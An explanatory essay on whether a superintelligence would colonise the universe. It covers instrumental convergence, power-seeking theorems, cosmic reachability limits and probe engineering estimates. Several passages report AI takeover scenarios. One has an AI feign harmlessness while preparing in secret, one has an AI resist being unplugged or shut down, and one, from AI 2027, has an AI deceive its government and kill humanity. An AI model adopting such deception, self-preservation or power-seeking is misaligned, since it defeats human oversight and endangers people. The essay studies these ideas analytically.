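# Whether a Superintelligence Would Expand Across the Universe, Leave for Other Universes, or Make Art

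## The scenario, the alternatives and the terms

In science fiction, an artificial mind that surpasses its makers often takes over the Earth, spreads through the galaxy and eventually fills the universe. Philosophers, physicists and computer scientists have also asked whether a superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms humans in practically every field, would do this. Some expect it to expand for as long as physics allows. Others think it would settle for modest resources, turn to ever smaller and denser machinery, leave for other universes, or devote itself to art or knowledge. Much of the disagreement stems from the question of what such a mind would want a universe for, which storytellers tend to skip.

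In a 2016 essay for Scientific American, *What Would a Machine as Smart as God Want?*, the science journalist John Horgan sorted some well-known films by what their machines want. He put *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* under power, *I, Robot* and *Ex Machina* under freedom, and Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* and Spike Jonze's *Her* under love. He pointed out that all three goals are social, because they require somebody else to dominate, escape from or be close to. He then asked what machines would want, and how they would pass the time, if they already had as much of each as they needed or had merged into one gigantic mind with nobody else around.

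His question assumes that the machine started with wants like ours and exhausted them, but it may have started with quite different ones. For example, a machine whose only aim is to calculate more digits of pi would never have needed company, and would always have more digits to calculate.

### Five answers, and which of them conflict

The first answer is expansion, in which the mind keeps acquiring matter and energy, probably using self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find. The second is that the mind stops once it has enough, because its goal is satiable, meaning that a limited amount of resources satisfies it completely. The third is the futurist John Smart's transcension hypothesis, in which advanced civilisations turn to ever smaller and denser structures and eventually leave the visible universe. The fourth is that the mind makes other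 universes or finds a way into them. The fifth is that it pursues art or knowledge. The novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined a cosmic mind as an artist, and the physicist Freeman Dyson guessed that it would be a scientist.

A mind cannot both expand without limit and stop once it has enough, though a mind with modest aims might still expand for safety. Density conflicts with expansion only in Smart's version, where a civilisation turns inward and departs, giving up the rest of the galaxy. An engineer could otherwise expand while packing every settled solar system as tightly as possible. Travel to other universes is compatible with nearly all the other options. An expanding mind could look for an exit while its probes fly outwards, and a mind that is content with very little matter but wants to last for ever might still have a reason to leave a universe whose stars are burning out.

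Art and knowledge are purposes, while the other four answers describe what the mind does with space and matter, so either purpose can be combined with any of the four. An artist might need only a desk, or might make whole universes, as Stapledon's does. A mathematician might want a proof of one particular theorem or of every theorem there is. Whether a superintelligence that makes art would also conquer the galaxy depends on how much matter its art takes.

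### Minds and their goals

The idea of a machine far above human ability goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician Irving John Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine". Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* reproduces the passage. The definition now commonly used comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote in a reference entry on the Alignment Forum. He defines a superintelligence as "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and explicitly includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would also have the same lead over the best chemist and the best diplomat.

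A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps with a final one. For someone who takes the bus to see a friend, the friend's company is a final goal and the bus ride is an instrumental one. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of a tax return, which people file to avoid trouble that would get in the way of everything else they want.

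The same paper contains the orthogonality thesis, which is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means, and a search for the best plan can serve any end. A satellite navigation system, for example, can find the quickest way to a casino as well as to a hospital, and improving its route-finding does not change where the driver wants to go. Bostrom's own examples are minds that care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible.

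Bostrom considers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would see what is worth doing and be moved to do it. He first cites David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate action without a desire. He then argues that the thesis could hold even if some beliefs can motivate action. A strong enough standing desire might override those beliefs, a very intelligent mind might never acquire them, or its makeup might be so alien that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. He also borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, which is all that Bostrom's notion of intelligence requires.

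That reply works, but it depends on a narrow meaning of "intelligence". The older definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom, and some people would say that a person who spends his life counting sand is not wise, however well he plans. The thesis is much less obvious under that broader definition. A mind could still be extremely capable, and therefore able to reshape a great deal of matter, without being wise in this sense.

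Bostrom concedes that a very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid may not stay clever for long. More importantly, the thesis concerns only what is possible. It does not imply that builders could easily give a superintelligence whatever goal they like, or show which goals are likely. Under the thesis, great intelligence alone is no reason to expect a taste for contemplation or a lust for conquest, though both are popular predictions. Anyone who predicts either needs a further premise, and Bostrom lists three possible sources: what the designers intended and managed to build, what a mind copied from a human brain would inherit, and instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources.

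Several arguments depend on whether the mind has rivals. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which can fend off any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its territory. A national government holds roughly that position inside its own borders. A singleton would hold it everywhere within reach, so a government of the whole Earth would not count if there were independent colonies nearby in space. The agency could be a superintelligent machine, a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, or even a moral code that everybody has adopted and helps to enforce. A singleton can be internally diverse. Horgan's merged machine would be a singleton, but a galaxy of competing machines would not, and competition might push them outwards even if none of them cared about expansion.

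### From a planet to the observable universe

In the familiar plot, the word "universe" can mean regions of vastly different sizes. A light year, the distance light travels in a year, is about 9.5 trillion kilometres. According to the magazine Lightspeed, the Sun is eight light minutes away, the next star a little over four light years, and the nearest large galaxy 2.52 million light years. For the largest scales, the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) worked out in *The Edges of Our Universe* which parts of space anyone starting from Earth could affect and which astronomers can see. He also estimated the power a civilisation could draw on at each stage.

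| Scale | Extent | Power available |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | The Earth and the sunlight that falls on it | 2 × 10¹⁷ watts |
| Star | The whole output of the Sun | 4 × 10²⁶ watts |
| Galaxy | All the stars of the Milky Way | 4 × 10³⁷ watts |
| Reachable universe | 16.5 billion light years in every direction, about 20 billion galaxies | 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts |
| Observable universe | 46.4 billion light years in every direction, about 400 billion galaxies | Mostly out of reach |

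Humanity now controls about 12 trillion watts, roughly a ten-thousandth of the figure for one planet. Each later step multiplies the power by a billion or more, so the claim that a superintelligence takes over the galaxy is far larger than the claim that it takes over the Earth.

The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a probe launched now could eventually reach. Ord's figure for it is an upper limit because it assumes travel at the speed of light, yet it includes fewer than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can see. Astronomers see the distant ones by light that left billions of years ago, when those galaxies were much closer. A probe launched now would have to start from today's greater distance, and that distance would keep growing as it travelled. Gravity holds each galaxy or small group of galaxies together, but the space between the groups is expanding at an accelerating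 rate.

Some arithmetic shows why this leads to a hard limit. Imagine a map that stretches along with space, so that distant galaxies keep their places on it, and measure everything in today's light years. (Cosmologists call this comoving distance.) Suppose for simplicity that space already doubled in size every 12 billion years, which is the rate Ord expects in the long run. In the first 12 billion years a ray of light would cross about 8.7 billion light years of the map. In the next 12 billion years it would cross only half as much, because every light year of real space now counts for less on the map, and in the following period half as much again. The total creeps up towards 17.3 billion light years and never passes it. In general the limit is

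$$D = \int_{\text{now}}^{\infty} \frac{c}{a(t)}\,dt,$$

where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the size of space relative to today. Ord's 16.5 billion light years comes from putting the measured expansion into this formula. About three galaxies cross the line every year.

A probe could still reach some galaxies beyond about 14.4 billion light years, the distance at which galaxies begin to recede faster than light, because the expansion also carries the probe along once it has covered part of the way. That distance is often mistaken for the limit of what can be reached. However, the cosmologist Tamara Davis (2025) notes in *The Expanding Universe* that most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a famous long-exposure photograph of a small patch of sky, have already passed permanently out of reach. Astronomers see these galaxies as they were in the past and will never see them as they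 are today.

All this depends on dark energy, the name for whatever drives the acceleration. Davis reports hints that it may change over time. If the acceleration weakens but continues, Ord expects roughly similar results, with only a finite number of galaxies ever within reach. If the acceleration does not last, the calculation will no longer hold, and the reachable universe could be far larger.

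### Four things people mean by "another universe"

Space extends beyond what astronomers can see. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), a paper on decision theory, cites a lower bound on the size of space of about 7.7 times the observable universe, at 99 per cent confidence, and reports no known proposal by cosmologists for an upper bound. Whether the rest counts as "another universe" depends partly on the definition. *La polémica del multiverso* (2020) defines the universe as everything that exists, has existed or ever will, which rules out a second one. A multiverse is a collection of universes that includes ours, so the idea makes sense only if "universe" means something smaller. The term "multiverse" is used for at least four different things.

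- Distant regions of space, including separate bubbles in a cosmos that is still inflating, that is, expanding extremely fast, in between. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin, in *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, conclude that every history with a non-zero probability happens in infinitely many such regions. Reaching one beyond the limit just described would mean outrunning the expansion of the space in between, which not even light can do.
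- Baby universes, new regions of space that form from ours and then separate from it. Reaching one would mean getting matter, or at least information, across before the connection closes. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman bring up this hope in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, and call it vastly more speculative than the rest of what they discuss.
- Branches in the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens, each in its own branch. Reaching another branch would mean sending a signal to a world where the event went differently, and standard quantum mechanics offers no channel for that.
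- A world whose inhabitants run ours as a simulation. Reaching it would mean influencing their computer, or them, from the inside. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence might take this possibility seriously enough for it to change what the superintelligence does.

Evidence for one kind of other universe is not evidence for the others. Even if inflation has produced endless distant regions, that would not show that anyone could make a baby universe in a laboratory. Baby universes are the only kind a superintelligence might build.

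### Could it, would it, and would anything stop it

Arguments about expansion often confuse ability, desire and obstacles. "Probes would take few resources to build, so it would launch them" infers desire from ability. "Nobody out there has done it, so it will not happen here" addresses none of the three, since we would also see no expansion if aliens could not expand, did not want to, were stopped by something, or did not exist.

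*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, describes how he thinks an AI could take over. Researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself and eventually does most of that work. It prepares in secret while pretending to be harmless, then acts openly. Bostrom adds that an agency with no opponents could take over much of the accessible universe with no more intelligence than humans already have, if it were patient and careful about risks to its own existence. The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. Bostrom compares a supercomputer among humans to a human among mice, and Davis asks what follows if it is more like an elephant among mice. His objection applies more to the takeover of the Earth, where the machine has to overcome people, than to the later stages,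 where Bostrom assumes that nobody is left to resist.

An agent that can do something may not want to. Bostrom gives reasons why a singleton might leave a technology undeveloped. It may have no use for the technology, or developing it may require too many resources. Doing so may also conflict with one of the singleton's final values or with a binding promise it made earlier. Finally, the singleton may fear that the technology would threaten its own unity, which is a serious worry if it is about to send self-copying machines so far away that its orders can't reach them quickly.

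The nearest obstacle to a superintelligence's expansion might be its makers, and the farthest is the expansion of space. In between, it might meet rivals, and if it starts late, they may already have taken everything worth having. Bostrom admits that a superintelligence unsure whether it has powerful rivals would face strategic considerations that nobody yet fully understands, and that these might qualify his case for expansion.

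## The case for expansion from the usefulness of resources

The best-known argument for expansion starts with a chess-playing robot, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) to argue that a machine with a harmless goal can still do harm. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) develops the example. The robot's only final goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. It cannot win while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to acquire both, and nothing in its goal rules out theft. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives", meaning that they will appear unless something in the design counteracts them. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the 2008 paper, he names space,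 time, free energy and matter as resources that help with almost every goal.

Most of those resources are in space, so Omohundro expects such machines to go there. A machine that arrives early can use the resources for longer and keep others away from them, so it would try to reach every region first. Spreading out would also make it safer, because damage is usually local and a machine with copies in many distant places is hard to destroy. The chess robot might therefore leave the solar system even though its goal has nothing to do with space.

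In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom applied this reasoning to a superintelligence without rivals. His argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. For almost any final goal, more matter and energy would allow a better result.
2. Once technology is mature, getting more costs very little.
3. A superintelligence would recognise this, and would take any step that does more for its goal than it costs.
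4. No rival stands in the way, and nothing in the goal counts against gathering resources.
5. Therefore a superintelligence with almost any final goal would go on gathering matter and energy for as long as physics allows.

Bostrom defends the first premise by arguing that the value of a resource depends on what its owner can make from it. With good enough technology, a mind could turn plain matter and energy into faster thought, a longer life, new living beings, simulated civilisations, backup copies or defences. Such projects could easily use up more than one planet. People who gather far more than they need often do it for status, friends or mates, which would be of no use to a mind with no society around it. Such a mind might seem to need only the computers that run it and perhaps a virtual world to live in, but on Bostrom's argument it could still use far more resources for these projects.

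The second premise depends on self-replicating probes, because the sender pays only for the first successful one, whatever that costs.

For the third premise, Omohundro relies on the expected utility theorem, a result from economics. He takes it to show that an agent must behave as if it were maximising some measure of value, or it can lose resources for nothing in return. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles for ever without becoming any better off. A machine that can redesign itself would look for such faults and remove them. Bostrom is less sure that it would. An agent loses little from inconsistent beliefs if nobody is clever enough to exploit them, and a singleton has the least to fear from exploitation. This doubt does not defeat the argument, which only requires a mind that usually prefers a better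 result to a worse one.

### Agents that seem to have no use for a galaxy

Bostrom applies the argument to agents that seem to have little reason to expand, such as one that cares only about what happens on its home planet. This agent could still use matter from elsewhere to build computers that work out better ways of running the planet, and to build stronger defences around it. Each addition would help less than the previous one, but getting more would also keep becoming easier, so the agent might never have a good reason to stop.

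This works well for nearby stars, but it cannot justify taking everything within reach. Ord's limit of 16.5 billion light years applies to the whole path of light that leaves now, including any return trip. A probe can therefore go no further than half that distance if it is to send back anything useful, even a message. A sphere of half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so only about 2.5 billion of the 20 billion reachable galaxies could ever benefit the planet. Occupying the others would not even protect it, because a rival that set out from one of them after the probes arrived could never reach the planet. Even an agent that cares about one planet would still have a reason to take billions of galaxies.

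Another of Bostrom's agents wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it cannot be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every clip meets the specification. Suppose it puts the chance of a mistake at one in a thousand, and each further check cuts that chance by nine tenths. The chance falls to one in ten thousand, then to one in a hundred thousand, and never reaches zero. If the agent wants the highest possible probability of success and has nothing better to do, it always gains a little by checking again, and it can use any amount of equipment to check.

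Bostrom adds the condition that gathering the resources has no downside that matters to the agent. This agent expands only because effort does not count against its goal at all. If each check counted against the goal by even one part in a million, the agent would check three more times and stop, because the fourth check would gain it less than that.

An impatient agent might also seem likely to stop. Suppose it values resources less, by a fixed percentage, for every year it has to wait for them. The value of future gains then shrinks exponentially, while the speed of light prevents its territory from growing nearly as fast. It looks as if the agent must eventually lose interest. Bostrom replies that the same discount applies to the costs. Let b be the benefit of a probe, c its cost, w the wait between launch and benefit, and r the yearly discount rate. Seen from today, a probe that the agent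 launches at time t is worth

$$e^{-rt}\left(b\,e^{-rw}-c\right).$$

The factor in front shrinks as t grows but is never negative, so if a launch is worthwhile today, the same launch will still be worthwhile in 100 million years.

Bostrom says that this holds up to a constant factor, and that factor includes the effect of the wait. A trip to the nearest large galaxy would take at least 2.5 million years. For an agent that discounts future benefits by one per cent a year, that wait divides the benefit by a one followed by almost eleven thousand zeros, and no galaxy contains enough to make up for that. Such an agent could keep travelling between neighbouring stars, where the wait might be only decades, and never cross to another galaxy.

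### The expanding sphere and its exceptions

Bostrom concludes that a singleton with any of an extremely wide range of goals would send probes in all directions. The probes would occupy a rough sphere around the home planet, which would grow at some fraction of the speed of light. Where matter is spread about evenly, the rate at which they gain resources would rise with the square of the time since launch, as the sphere's surface area does. In the flat disc of the Milky Way, it would rise only in proportion to the time. As the probes spread between galaxies, the gains would come in bursts, and the expansion of space would eventually end them.

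Bostrom also describes cases where the conclusion does not follow. An agent with immature technology may spend more on acquiring resources than they are worth to it. Known or suspected rivals can also change the agent's best course of action. So can a suspicion that it lives in a simulation, since its best course would then depend on what kind of simulation it thinks it is in.

He adds that the thesis predicts what such a mind would seek but not how it would get it. A superintelligence might exploit physics that nobody has discovered yet, so the sphere of probes is a guess about how it would gather resources, and its actual method could look quite different from outside.

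### What the theorems prove

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a small mathematical model. The model divides a universe into regions, and at each step an agent chooses an action in every region. Some actions use up resources and some produce them. Others require the agent to already hold certain resources, which is how the model represents space travel. The agent scores the final state of each region and picks the plan with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there can change that region's score.

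The argument's central idea is a "cheap lunch", a course of action that may need resources at first but returns them all and yields something new. Solar panels are an example, since they eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them. Suppose a region offers a cheap lunch and the agent does not care what happens there. If the resources gained would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.

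A little concern for the region does not change this. Let u be the best score the agent can get elsewhere without the region's resources, U the score it can get elsewhere with them, and Δ the largest difference that the state of the region itself can make to the score. Every optimal plan takes resources from the region whenever

$$U > u + \Delta.$$

The proofs are short, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that anyone who already finds the informal argument obvious will find the theorems trivial. The results depend mostly on the assumptions that the agent knows how every plan will turn out, cares only about the final state, and is not part of the world it acts on, and that extra resources never harm it. Even under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees only that the agent takes something from the region, not that it takes everything.

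They get closer to that with a toy example, the Bit Universe, where each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which permanently destroys it and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns every bit or all but one. However, the proof requires at least as many 0s elsewhere as the region has bits. If the rest of the universe contained only three 0s, the agent would need only three units of energy and could leave the region's remaining bits alone.

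In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask how many goals favour keeping options open. They use Markov decision processes, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A goal is an assignment of rewards to states. They define a state's power, roughly, as how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals.

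A small example shows why the action that leaves an agent more options tends to be the better one. An agent can stay at home, which leads to one final arrangement of matter, or launch a probe, which lets it choose among three others. We don't know the agent's goal, so we give each of the four arrangements a random value between 0 and 1. Each is equally likely to have the highest value, so launching is the better choice for three goals out of four. The best of n such values averages n/(n + 1), so the agent can expect 1/2 if it stays at home and 3/4 if it launches. If launching offered a thousand arrangements instead of three, staying at home would be better for only one goal in 1,001.

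Turner and colleagues' argument works even if the values are not random. Swapping the value of the home arrangement with that of a distant one turns any goal that favours staying at home into one that favours launching. At least as many goals therefore favour launching, which offers more options, as favour staying. They use this kind of swap to prove that, in many environments, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown for most goals, because shutdown leaves it only one state.

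By the same arithmetic, the case for expansion weakens as an agent's options increase. Going from one option to two raises the expected result from 1/2 to 2/3, but the thousandth option adds only about a millionth. An agent with 999 options still does better on average with one more, but a tiny loss elsewhere would outweigh the gain. The gains don't shrink this way if the agent wants as many of something as possible, such as paperclips. When they do shrink, the argument depends heavily on expansion using few resources.

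The theorems cover optimal behaviour in finite worlds the agent can observe completely. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, and they give an example in which seeking power is a detour for most goals. They also accept that designers usually try to specify a good goal, so a count of all possible goals is a poor guide to the goals machines will have.

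Philosophers disagree about how much of the instrumental convergence thesis remains. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in it but points out that one cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. He thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. The superintelligence in the expansion story is usually such an agent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish a version of the thesis strong enough to support the usual fears of catastrophe.

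### Why it would not simply leave the Earth alone

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the supplement, they imagine a superintelligence that wants a hundred, ten thousand, or ten million strange things. This version is harder to rebut than a story about paperclips, because a single want with no upper limit would be enough to make the superintelligence expand, even if modest means satisfied all the others. They expect such a superintelligence to claim all the stars as resources. It would prefer not to share the universe with another superintelligence, which would take part of it. Several superintelligences that had agreed to divide the universe would have the same reason to keep newcomers out.

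Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that a mind with all the stars available would still take the Earth's sunlight. He is answering the common objection that such a mind would not bother with the Earth. If the mind surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a large set of orbiting collectors that captures much of its light, leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77.18. Arnault would not notice the loss, but being rich does not give him a reason to pay.

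Benson-Tilsen and Soares make a similar point with their model. To show that a superintelligence would spare the Earth, one would have to show that stripping it would use more resources than it yields. Pointing to more energy elsewhere is not enough, because the mind can take both. They doubt that anyone could show this, given that each square metre of land receives about ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly another hundred million in living matter. Yudkowsky and Soares also mention a more urgent motive. People who have built one superintelligence can build another, so a mind that wants the universe to itself has a reason to stop them, perhaps long before it has any use for their land.

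The comparison with Arnault shows that an agent won't necessarily give something away just because it would lose little by doing so. But people do give small sums to things they care about slightly, and sparing the Earth would take such a small share of a superintelligence's resources that very faint concern would be enough. In the inequality above, Δ would only have to exceed a minute gain. Faint concern is a weaker answer to the motive of preventing rivals, but a mind strong enough to take the stars might be able to prevent them without killing anyone. Concern can also be dangerous. The agent in the Bit Universe rearranges a region it cares about to suit itself rather than leaving it alone. Even a mind that spared the Earth could take everything else, so the Earth's survival would not be evidence against expansion.

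### Probes, and what they would build

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) turned these ideas into a detailed scenario with two endings. They present it as their best guess and as one of many possible futures. In the "race" ending, the United States uses a superintelligent AI to industrialise rapidly and build robots, while the AI deceives it. Once there are enough robots, the AI kills all humans with a bioweapon, continues industrialising and launches self-replicating probes to colonise space. Cityview (2026) quotes the closing line: "Earth-born civilization has a glorious future ahead of it — but not with us." The scenario gives a possible order of events, in which the AI takes over first and then launches probes using industry that already exists. It adds no reason to expect the launch beyond the usefulness of resources.

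Whether anything glorious would spread depends on what the probes build. According to an argument from 2026, instrumental convergence holds, but the result is likely to be more varied than the single repeated product, such as paperclips, that people often picture. Paperclips cannot respond to an unforeseen threat, so a mind that wants to keep its paperclips must also keep some flexible intelligence to look after them. That intelligence has to be close by, because an outpost in the nearest large galaxy would wait five million years for an answer from home. Outposts that make their own decisions for that long are separate minds for most purposes. They would probably also diverge, since conditions vary and a mind specialised for its surroundings needs less equipment than one ready for everything.

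Distance does make it hard to believe that a single mind could control many galaxies in detail. But a superintelligence that wanted paperclips would use no more matter for guards than safety required, so in a universe with few threats, nearly all the matter could still become paperclips. The guards might have no experiences, or mostly unpleasant ones. The superintelligence would also have a reason to limit how much they differ, because an outpost that developed other goals would become a rival in control of a galaxy.

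## How far probes could reach and what launching them would cost

Bostrom's case for expansion depends on distant resources being easy to obtain for anyone with mature technology. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate what it would take to send a self-replicating probe from one solar system to every reachable galaxy. They were writing about a future human civilisation, but the requirements would be the same for a superintelligence. They assume that people will eventually be able to reproduce any natural process and automate any task, and otherwise rely on known physics.

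### A 30-gram machine and the rocket to stop it

The replicator is the part of the probe that lands and copies itself. In 1980 Robert Freitas designed a fusion-powered replicator that would weigh 500 tonnes and take 500 years to copy itself, and Armstrong and Sandberg take its weight as the upper limit. They settle on 30 grams, including the AI and the arms. One of their examples is the acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram yet grows into a tree that uses sunlight to make more acorns. A replicator would have a harder start, since it would have to extract its materials from an asteroid, without soil or air.

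A probe's data would weigh almost nothing. The physicist Jay Olson (2022) writes in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* that existing techniques can store hundreds of petabytes in a gram of DNA, and that estimates for a human brain are often in the hundreds of terabytes. At those figures, one gram could hold the data of about a thousand brains.

A launcher at home would bring the probe up to speed, so the probe would need to carry only the fuel for stopping. The amount follows from the relativistic rocket equation,

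$$\Delta v = c\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{I}{c}\,\ln\frac{m_0}{m_1}\right),$$

where Δv is the speed it has to lose, m₀ is the mass of the whole probe, m₁ is the mass of the replicator that remains at the end, and I is the specific impulse, roughly the speed of the exhaust. Armstrong and Sandberg put I at 0.0843 times the speed of light for a fusion rocket. For a probe that arrives at 80 per cent of light speed, the equation gives

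$$\frac{m_0}{m_1}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}\,0.8}{0.0843}\right)\approx 450{,}000.$$

Landing 30 grams takes a probe of 13.6 tonnes, which Armstrong and Sandberg round up to 15. The mass rises steeply with speed. Stopping from 99 per cent of light speed would take a fusion rocket of more than a billion tonnes or a fission rocket heavier than Jupiter. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore use fission at 50 per cent of light speed, fusion at 80 per cent and antimatter at 99 per cent, where a five-kilogram probe is enough.

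### Spare probes and a dismantled planet

At such speeds a grain of dust hits like a bomb. Armstrong and Sandberg suppose that a probe can survive the energy of a grenade, about 800 kilojoules, and repair itself afterwards. At 99 per cent of light speed, a grain about a hundredth of a millimetre across would exceed that. To expect one probe to arrive, the sender has to launch

$$R = e^{dA\rho}$$

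of them, where d is the distance, A is the probe's cross-section and ρ is the number of dangerous grains per unit of volume. For the longest trips at 99 per cent of light speed this comes to about 31, and Armstrong and Sandberg allow 40. At the two lower speeds the answer is below two, so they send two probes to each galaxy.

The energy would come from a Dyson swarm made out of Mercury. Work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, and a tenth of that power goes into launching rock off the planet, which takes nine megajoules per kilogram. Half of the rock is suitable for collectors, and each batch takes five years to process and move into orbit.

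On these figures, the first square kilometre of collecting area lifts enough material in five years for more than 600 others. Each of those does the same, and so on until Mercury is gone after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the planet removed in the last four years. The exact figures matter little because the growth is exponential. Even if the collecting area grew only tenfold every five years, dismantling Mercury would take less than a century.

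### Six hours of sunlight

The swarm would power fixed launchers such as coilguns, which accelerate an object with a series of magnetic coils. Earlier models usually had colonists moving from star to star in short hops. Armstrong and Sandberg instead aim a probe directly at every galaxy, since a longer trip takes more time but no more fuel. Each replicator that arrives builds its own swarm and sends slower probes to the stars around it, so two or three generations of replicators could colonize nearly every star within reach.

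| Launch speed and fuel for stopping | Mass of each probe | Farthest reach, in light years | Galaxies | Probes | Time to supply the energy | The same with a 500-tonne replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed, fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 billion | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% of light speed, fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 billion | 762 million | 1.52 billion | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
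| 99% of light speed, antimatter | 5 kilograms | 13.3 billion | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

In the fusion case, the energy of motion of one probe is

$$(\gamma-1)\,mc^2=\tfrac{2}{3}\times 15{,}000\ \text{kg}\times c^2\approx 9\times10^{20}\ \text{joules},$$

where γ, the relativistic factor, is 5/3 at this speed. Humanity takes more than two years to use that much. Two probes for each of the 762 million galaxies make 1.52 billion probes, which together need 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun puts out 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The swarm converts a third of this, and the launchers waste half of what they receive, which leaves about 6.3 × 10²⁵ watts. At that rate the energy takes 21,600 seconds to collect, and these are the six hours of the title. With a 500-tonne replicator every probe would be almost 17 million times heavier, and the same sum gives 11,400 years. Even that is short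 compared with the three million years that a probe at this speed would need to reach the nearest large galaxy.

The six-hour figure measures the energy needed, and a real launch would take much longer. Finishing in six hours would require firing 70,000 probes a second. A coilgun that accelerated its load at a million times the Earth's gravity would need a barrel six million kilometres long. Armstrong and Sandberg mention lasers and particle beams as ways to avoid long barrels, and they do not expect anyone to devote a whole star to the project. They argue that a civilisation spread over a few star systems could launch the probes with a small part of the resources it takes in.

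The table's largest figure, 4.13 billion galaxies, is well below Ord's 20 billion for the reachable universe. Ord assumes travel at the speed of light and starts from a higher estimate of how many galaxies there are.

### Which assumptions carry the result

Armstrong and Sandberg consider rocket efficiency and dust density the most vulnerable parts of the design. Both affect the result exponentially, but the result would hold even with a much less efficient rocket. At half the assumed efficiency, a fusion probe would weigh about 3,000 tonnes, and the six hours would become about seven weeks. The design also needs a different fuel, because the reaction they use burns tritium, half of which decays every 12 years. Helium-3 is stable and releases about as much energy when it fuses with deuterium.

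If there were ten times as many large dust grains, the 31 probes needed for each of the farthest galaxies would become 31 to the tenth power, or hundreds of trillions. Armstrong and Sandberg add that travel beyond the Local Group, the few dozen galaxies that gravity binds to ours, would then be problematic. Their formula does not give that result for the probe they describe, because the nearest galaxies outside the group are about two thousand times closer than the farthest ones in the table.

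More probes are needed if each one is wider, because a wider probe hits more dust. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that every probe coasts with a cross-section of one square centimetre, which would make a 15-tonne probe as dense as water 150 kilometres long. With a cross-section of one square metre, their dust model requires about a dozen probes for each of the nearest galaxies outside the Local Group. With ten times as much dust, it requires about 80 billion for each, and the farthest galaxies are out of reach in either case. Shielding might change this a great deal. Armstrong and Sandberg suggest a light shield that flies ahead of the probe, and they suspect that their model overestimates the number of large grains.

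Direct launches also require machines that still work after a very long time. Ord calculates that even at the speed of light it would take 30 billion years, more than twice the present age of the universe, to get to half of the reachable galaxies. Clocks on a moving probe run slow, but only by a factor of seven at 99 per cent of light speed. According to *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, a rocket that never stopped accelerating could get nearly as far as the expansion of space allows in about 100 years of its own time, but a coasting probe cannot keep accelerating. In his Aeon essay *Capturing the cosmos*, Olson notes that gas, dust and cosmic rays are less intense between galaxies than between stars, but that a probe is exposed to them for far longer. He thinks it may need extra shielding and regular repairs to its stored data.

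Shorter hops would ease most of these problems. Olson (2015), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, considers probes that gather material and copy themselves on the way, and says the whole expansion would require launching exactly one probe. Most hops would cover millions of light years instead of billions, so each probe would encounter less dust and spend less time dormant.

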